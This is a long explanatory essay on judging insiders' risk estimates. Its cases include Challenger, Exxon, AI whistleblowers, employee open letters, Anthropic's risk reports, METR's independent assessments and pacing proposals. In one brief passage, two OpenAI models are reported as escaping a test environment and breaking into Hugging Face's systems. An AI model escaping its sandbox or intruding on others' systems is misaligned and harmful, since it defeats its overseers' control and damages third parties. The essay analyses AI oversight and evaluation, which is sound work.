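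Like thirty years without a catastrophe, the shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger proved little. Even if the engineers were right that the risk of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, the shuttle had about a 79% chance of completing those 24 flights safely.

On the night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 12°C because they feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers and approved the launch. The officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original advice or the recent history of damaged joints, according to *Need to Sustain Launch Risk Assessment Process Improvements* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The commission thought it very unlikely that they would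 have launched if they had known all the facts.

The engineers were right about the cold, but they hadn't made the best case from their own data. They looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which had happened in both cool and warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. NASA and Thiokol also had records of the undamaged flights, but nobody put the two sets together until the commission did. The combined records showed that only three of the 20 flights with joints at 19°C or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all four of the flights at 17°C or colder. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.3% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage.

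### The better-placed group was also wrong

NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to work out how dangerous the early flights had been. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, put the risk at about 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 for some others. Someone who believed the managers in 1981 would have underestimated the first flight's risk more than 8,000-fold, while believing the engineers would have meant underestimating it about eightfold, which is still a serious mistake.

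The accident record alone can't show that the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was too optimistic. Twenty-four safe flights followed by a loss are about 800 times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight as at 1 in 100,000. But they are only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 12 as at 1 in 100. The 1 in 12 figure comes from a detailed model that NASA built after it lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. If that figure is right, there was only a 12% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so either NASA was lucky or the figure is somewhat too high.

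Most of the missing risk came from dangers that people had noticed but underestimated. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a thorough analysis in 1981 would have put the risk at about 1 in 42, because it would have greatly underrated both the boosters and the debris that fell off during launch. Insulating foam from the fuel tank eventually broke a hole in Columbia's wing. An engineer can understand the tank or the wing very well and still miss how the tank might damage the wing, and tests of separate parts rarely reveal such interactions.

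*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk also did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, even as NASA gained experience, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. It fell substantially only after the two accidents had made those dangers obvious. Between the accidents, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a regulator's directive. More debris then hit the Shuttle, and the total risk rose by about 80%.

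Other new rockets had similar hidden risks. For the early Atlas, the total risk was about three times the known risk, and for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets it was about ten times. These multiples vary too much to use as a formula. But when people who work on a new and complicated system sincerely estimate its risk at 1 in 100, an outsider has good reason to suspect that the true risk is several times higher.

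### Exxon's forecasts and its advertisements

Scientists at the oil company Exxon were right about global warming, but the company's public statements were misleading. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared projections that company scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. The projections averaged 0.2°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of independent researchers.

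Exxon's managers had at least received the information, since a 1982 briefing on global warming circulated widely among them. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes examined company documents that took a position on whether people were warming the planet. About 80% of the internal documents accepted that they were, while 81% of the company's paid newspaper editorials expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. Oreskes is a longstanding critic of the industry, but anyone can compare the old projections with the temperature record.

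Exxon's scientists published much of their work in journals, so outsiders could learn their conclusions without a leak. Independent climate scientists reached the same conclusions. Claims about a system are harder to check when only the company's own staff can examine it.

### The price of speaking

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned. The following month he revealed that he had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He had expected his refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites estimates that the shares were worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

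OpenAI had apparently used such agreements since 2017. People who signed could never criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. More than 500 people may have signed. After the news site Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's shares and never would, and it released most former employees from their promises.

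Before then, the fact that few former OpenAI employees criticised the company was almost no evidence of how many were worried. If there were 500 former employees, the public would have heard from almost none of them whether 250 were seriously worried or only 25. Outsiders might have found the silence reassuring, and they couldn't allow for the effect of the agreements because the agreements were themselves secret.

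Kokotajlo's willingness to give up so much money is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right about the danger, since people sometimes make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

On 4 June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling the public about serious risks, possibly including human extinction. They asked AI companies to do four things:

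- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- create an anonymous way to report concerns
- support open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who gave his name.

Anthropic has since removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements, and OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. AIWI reports that by early 2026, Anthropic was the only major developer that had explicitly said that no such agreement could prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Meta and xAI had disclosed no comparable protection.

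Confidentiality agreements can silence employees even when a court wouldn't enforce them, because few employees know the agreements are unenforceable or want to test them in court. Owning shares adds to the pressure, because employees of a private company often can't sell theirs without its cooperation (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Employees may also worry that complaining will make it harder to find another job in a small industry where people know one another.

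Loyalty can keep people quiet even when nobody threatens them. An employee who thinks her company is more careful than its rivals may fear that a public warning would only help them. She may also believe she can do more good by staying and arguing privately. The Thiokol engineers took their concerns to their managers and NASA, as loyal employees usually do, so the public learned of the concerns only after seven people had died.

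### Warnings the law does not protect

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or other violations. They offer little help to an employee whose company is doing something dangerous but legal, which is common with new technologies.

California partly filled this gap with SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a covered developer may report a violation of the law, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk. But only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents may report a danger that breaks no law. It is unclear whether that group includes most technical staff or only a small safety team.

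The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The AI system must contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
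- by escaping the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however much damage it does. The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and report to their boards on its use every quarter. A company that retaliates faces a fine of up to $10,000, or 0.002% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer, although the employee can also sue for damages. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis, even though AI companies often hire contractors to test their systems.

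The EU's AI Act relies on an existing whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the Act since August 2026. The directive covers contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, and it forbids retaliation against relatives who work in the same field. It also protects some disclosures to the public, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. But it only protects reports about breaches of EU law, and a researcher in San Francisco might find it hard to enforce European rights against a Californian employer.

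The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law by late August. The Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety even if nobody has broken the law, and no contract could remove that protection. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the Act probably wouldn't cover highly speculative future harms, or disclosures to journalists and campaign groups.

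The table shows roughly which warnings each would protect:

| Warning | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety employee tells the government that a current system could help someone make a biological weapon | Yes | If it concerns a breach of EU law | Yes |
| A contractor says the same | No | If it concerns a breach of EU law | Yes, in the 2026 version |
| An employee tells the government that systems several years away could escape control | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
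| An employee tells a newspaper about a danger | No | In limited cases | No |

An employee's opinion about the chance of a future catastrophe is therefore among the least protected warnings, although it is what an outsider judging the risk would most like to hear. Even protected warnings mostly go to officials, who may not publish them. Better laws could help a government learn about a danger while the public still hears nothing.

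### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately.

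In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, made that day, 867 people had given their names and 267 had signed anonymously. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those named. Figures in a blog post by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, show what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening:

| Employer | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
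|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4% of the companies' combined staff had signed. The number of signatures across all companies passed 1,300 within a week, which would raise the share only slightly. These percentages are rough because the signatories include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers, and the Google row seems to divide signatures from the whole company by the staff of DeepMind alone.

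The 4% of staff who signed the letter don't show how many agreed with it. The figure would be 4% if 80% agreed and one in 20 of those signed, or if only 5% agreed and four in five of those signed. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences, disliked the wording or been on holiday.

If worried employees are more likely to sign than others, not signing is evidence that someone isn't worried, but only weak evidence. Suppose half of 1,000 employees are worried, and 10% of the worried and 2% of the others sign. Then 50 worried people and 10 others sign. Of the 940 who don't, 450 are worried, or about 48%, which is only slightly below the 50% in the whole workforce.

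The signatures are weaker evidence than they would have been in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so few of their employees were going against their own interests by signing it. Some may even have felt pressure to sign. The companies could also benefit from rules that slow their rivals, or from a reputation for building extraordinarily powerful systems. But the signatories work for companies that compete fiercely with each other, and almost a quarter wanted to hide their names, so signing evidently didn't feel safe to everyone.

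The letter, like the 2023 statement on AI risk, attracted people with quite different views. One OpenAI signatory, Leo Gao, described a "deadly race" and said survival required a coordinated slowdown. Another, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". Nate Soares, who thinks the danger is extreme, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean anything from computer break-ins to the end of humanity.

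The letter is most useful about what its signatories can observe. They see how much of their companies' research AI already does and how quickly new systems improve, so outsiders should take them seriously when they say automated research may be close. Their view of whether people would then lose control of AI deserves less weight.

Insiders don't always learn of a problem first, either. Shortly before the letter, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The incident alarmed many people at AI companies, so some signatories were probably reacting to public news.

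Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Fortune (2026) noted that Hubinger's estimate of the danger was close to the 10% that the typical AI researcher gave in a 2022 survey for the risk of losing control of advanced AI. His estimate may therefore rest largely on arguments that outsiders already know.

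### Asking staff anonymously

Journalists can protect the identities of people who would never sign a public letter. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who warned that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. This shows that the fear isn't confined to a few people who have resigned. But it doesn't show how common the fear is, because the two companies have about 16,000 employees, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

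An anonymous survey could measure this if it reached a representative sample of staff, but one that has attracted attention falls well short of that. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned losing shares. However, the survey asked about concerns over capability and accuracy as well as safety, so some respondents may have kept quiet only about something like an exaggerated sales claim. It is also unclear how many worked for companies that build the most advanced systems.

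AIWI has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University, for staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It asks what concerns staff have and what stops them from speaking up, and AIWI has promised to publish a report. The survey doesn't record respondents' IP addresses, and it includes questions about the industry that an impostor would probably get wrong. But anyone at the six companies can take part, so people with a grievance may be more likely to respond. A company could get a more representative answer by letting an independent organisation survey a random sample of its staff and publish the results and the response rate.

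## How AI companies judge the risks of their own systems

AI companies make official judgements about risk in their leaders' predictions and in long reports on the models they have built. These are separate from the personal views of employees who sign letters or talk to reporters. The companies have evidence that nobody else has seen, but they also have a great deal of money at stake.

### Two arguments for ignoring them

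One common argument dismisses the companies' warnings as marketing or a bid for favourable regulation:

1. A company gains when people think its technology could be catastrophic, because the technology then sounds powerful and governments may pass rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.
2. Its leaders would therefore issue warnings whether or not they believed them.
3. Their warnings are therefore no evidence of danger.

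Warning that its own systems could be catastrophic only partly helps an AI company commercially. Few industries advertise their products as a possible cause of human extinction, and although such a warning may impress investors, it can also frighten customers and help someone suing the company.

People often gain by saying what they believe, so the fact that an AI company benefits from warning about AI doesn't show that the warning is insincere. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI ten months later, so he didn't invent the warning to sell its products, though he may have other reasons for repeating it now.

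OpenAI's record on regulation is hard to interpret. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The next year, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train, saying such rules should be federal. That may have been its real reason, but a company that supported regulation only when it burdened others might have given the same one.

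The third step holds only if the warning is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, and even then the warning gives an outsider no reason to lower their estimate of the risk. The outsider would still have to consider similar warnings from people such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023.

Critics on the other side make a parallel argument about reassurances:

1. A company loses sales, and may face lawsuits, when people think its current products are dangerous.
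2. It would therefore call them safe whether or not they were.
3. Its reassurances are therefore no evidence of safety.

The second step is more plausible here because research sponsored by drug and tobacco companies has tended to favour their products. But how plausible it is depends on whether outsiders can check the company's reassurance. If a company says that its model failed 95 of 100 published tests of virology skills, anyone with access to the model can repeat the tests, but they can't check a statement that the company takes safety seriously.

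A company can have motives both to overstate and to understate risk, because its warnings are mostly about future systems and its reassurances are mostly about current ones. The most profitable message might be that AI will soon be immensely powerful and dangerous, that today's products are safe, and that this company is unusually careful. An outsider learns little from this message, but learns more when a company admits that one of its current safeguards failed.

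### Pressures on a company's estimate

Each pressure on a company's estimate would leave different evidence:

| Pressure | Likely effect on the stated risk | Evidence that it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting investment | Raises it for future systems | Bolder claims to investors than in technical reports |
| Recruiting researchers who worry about AI | Raises it | Prominent warnings, but little computing power for the safety team |
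| Rules that burden rivals | Raises it | Support only for rules the company already follows |
| Sales | Lowers it for current products | Bad test results that appear only after a launch |
| Liability | Lowers it | Private estimates higher than the published ones |
| Competition | Lowers it | Safety thresholds that loosen as models approach them |
| Selling shares | Could do either | Different accounts of the same risk in different documents |

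Selling shares could lead an AI company to understate or overstate the risks of its systems. Executives want a high share price, but American investors can sue if the company's filing leaves out an important risk, so lawyers list almost every danger they can think of. Investors learn very little from a general statement that AI may cause harm, and much more from an admission that the company has crossed one of its own safety thresholds.

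The best evidence comes from comparing a company's private statements with its public ones, as historians did with Exxon. An outside evaluator has now made part of that comparison for Anthropic.

### Company leaders as forecasters

Leaders' predictions about what AI will be able to do are easier to check than their estimates of danger. These six date from 2024 and 2025:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
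| Elon Musk, founder of xAI, on X, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Too early |
| Dario Amodei, on *The Ezra Klein Show*, April 2024: models could need Anthropic's third level of safeguards in 2024 or 2025 | Right: Anthropic applied them in May 2025, as a precaution |
| Amodei, on Lex Fridman's podcast, November 2024: AI will probably score 90% on SWE-bench in a year | Slightly high: 80.9% at the end of 2025 |
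| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, at the DealBook Summit, December 2024: progress will get harder in 2025 | Too low: the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% by the end of 2025 |
| Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Too early for the software industry as a whole |
| Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025: systems that can find new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Right, and probably too cautious: AI produced major new mathematical results in 2026, but had already contributed to smaller ones in 2025 |

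Whether Amodei's prediction about code came true depends on whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said it had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main products. But most programmers work elsewhere, so someone who took the prediction to cover all code would have been badly misled.

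Inside knowledge gave Amodei no visible advantage in forecasting the SWE-bench result. He predicted 90%, while the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed gave a median forecast of 88%, which was slightly closer.

Musk and Amodei made the two clearest overestimates, both by expecting change too soon. Such forecasts would suit a company seeking investment, but someone who sincerely believes in fast progress and forgets how slowly other businesses adopt new tools would also be likely to make them. Pichai, who also ran an AI company, made the opposite mistake.

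Six predictions are too few to measure anyone's calibration, and journalists are more likely to repeat bold predictions than dull ones. Some predictions are also too vague to score. In January 2025, for example, Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output, but he didn't say how many companies or by how much. A leader who wanted the public to trust his forecasts could publish 50 a year with probabilities attached.

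Outsiders can reasonably take these leaders seriously when they predict a new ability, while allowing that it may arrive a year or more later than they expect. Their record doesn't show that their estimates of catastrophic risk are reliable, for the same reason that a superforecaster's record doesn't.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, covers February to July and rates four kinds of threat. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, two of the ratings rose but neither went above "low". One of the two, for misaligned behaviour (AI acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, had been "very low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models for chemical and biological weapons.

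Anthropic could lose customers over that disclosure, so it is better evidence of candour than a general warning about the future. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of AI companies, had been sceptical of such reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose. He adds that this assumes the company isn't silently leaving out the worst facts.

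A company can report candidly on its systems and still reason badly about them. METR (2026), the non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

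Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, makes a similar complaint in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* about Anthropic's apparent claim that AI had quadrupled its staff's productivity. Redwood thinks staff surveys are among the best measures available, but Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it conducted the survey behind this figure. Anthropic also left unclear what it meant by the figure and how firmly it believed it.

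Much of the confusion comes from people measuring different things. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that AI coding tools had at least doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, overall progress may not have doubled, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

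The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, which was less definite, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

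METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the August report understated how much AI was accelerating research. The report's wording was literally consistent with the private estimate but left readers with the wrong impression. If a doctor's best estimate of a patient's temperature is 38.9°C, "not yet 39" is true, but "about 39" is more useful. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

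### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

On 5 November, METR also published its own investigation. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

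Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an analysis that used an index combining scores on many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. AP (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

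METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would be 1.2. On these figures, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). The speed-up compared with having no AI at all would be larger, because the earlier period already included some help from AI. The estimate is close enough to two that METR's guess neither clearly confirms nor refutes the sentence in Anthropic's August report.

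Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is sensible if rapid progress is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets could give the same one.

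METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what Anthropic had removed. Readers can't see the removed material, so anyone who accepts the conclusions is deferring to METR's judgement as well as trusting its honesty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that readers should only have to trust that evaluators aren't lying. If evaluators publish their evidence, outside scientists can form their own views and see which evaluators are competent. METR's report on Anthropic fell well short of her standard. Redactions can matter less. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

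The assessment also surprised some well-informed outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's leaders had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their research, and on this question, people who believed them would have made better predictions than people who discounted the claims as marketing.

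On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said so in an amended S-1, the document that a company files before selling shares to the American public. The threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on observations of current models. It could therefore say it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

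The filing came five days after METR's assessment, which may have influenced it, but the company could have reached the same view on its own. The admission was specific and appeared in a document that investors can sue over, so it is stronger evidence than a similar remark in an interview. It is evidence that research is accelerating, but much weaker evidence about whether that will end in catastrophe.

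### What makes an evaluator independent

Companies can choose evaluators who are likely to judge them favourably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially. Financial independence is necessary, but an unpaid evaluator can still mislead the public if they see only what the company selects or need its permission to publish.

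Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find serious problems in 30. If companies can veto publication and block 25 of those 30, the public will see 75 reports, of which 70 (93%) are favourable. If the evaluators are allowed to announce that a company has blocked a report, the public will know that 25 are missing and can guess that they were unfavourable.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

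| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records, for six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment | None for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
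| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and some of the worst risks could arise during that internal use. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce will publicly list the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

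NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot is much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but thinks the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

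OpenAI's terms also vary between evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside the company for four months, including on how models behave during training. Apollo may publicly explain the limits OpenAI placed on its work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had asked in September for time to fix any problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay protects the public when the problem is a security flaw, but a long one could keep buyers from learning of a problem until after a launch.

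Anthropic's terms look better on paper. It couldn't veto METR's November assessment, but its redactions still prevented readers from checking the main conclusion. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, so it is impossible to tell whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic.

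METR has interests of its own that could affect its judgement. It announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need the companies' money. But it does need them to grant it access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could jeopardise its future access. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Donors worried about AI may also prefer alarming findings to dull ones. However, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply look for reasons to be alarmed.

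### A six-week delay

Outsiders can also judge a company by what it gives up. Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

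The delay probably costs Anthropic money, though it is hard to say how much. If the next model would earn an extra $1 billion a month until a rival caught up, losing six weeks of that income would cost about $1.4 billion. But smaller-scale research continues, and the company might recover some of the loss by using the time to plan a better training run. The announcement also came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to reduce what investors had paid in the offering.

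Suppose a leader who sincerely feared the technology would order such a delay 30% of the time, and one who cared only about the company's reputation would do so 10% of the time. An outsider who had put the probability that Amodei was sincere at 50% should then raise it to 75%. The delay is much weaker evidence about how dangerous the technology is.

The delay may do very little to reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, modelled the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, or about one day for every two weeks of delay. One company can't hold back a whole industry, though the group had reason to stress this because it wants much stronger measures. A company can show that it is sincere by making a large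 sacrifice, even if the sacrifice achieves almost nothing.

### "Regulatory capture"

Because one company can do so little alone, Amodei also proposed legislation for the companies that build the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

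David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The charge has some basis, because safety rules can impose similar costs on companies of very different sizes. A compliance cost of £20 million a year would be 0.2% of revenue for a company earning £10 billion and 20% for one earning £100 million. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and gives evaluators access, so those rules would change little for it.

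Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. A mandatory wait would first delay whichever company had the strongest model, and in November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's first. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a 75-day wait would use up most of it. But if rivals soon had to wait too, the rule would help preserve that lead. Under the plan, the government could also block Anthropic's own training runs.

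Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Rivals might agree because they all see the same danger, or because they would benefit from keeping newcomers out. Their response to amendments could help distinguish these motives. If legislators exempted newcomers and made the largest companies pay for inspections, a company seeking protection from competition would probably withdraw its support, while one that feared the technology would have reason to accept the change.

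Even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfish, the rules could still be good. Safety regulations that keep out airlines that can't afford proper maintenance, for example, benefit both large airlines and passengers.

The companies also disagree about what to limit. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that predicting the next word is about as hard as guessing among ten equally likely words.

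Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards other kinds of training it doesn't capture. Each company might prefer a measure on which its own models would face fewer restrictions. But Kaplan also published Anthropic's perplexity figures, and OpenAI has released its own, so outside researchers can begin to test these objections.
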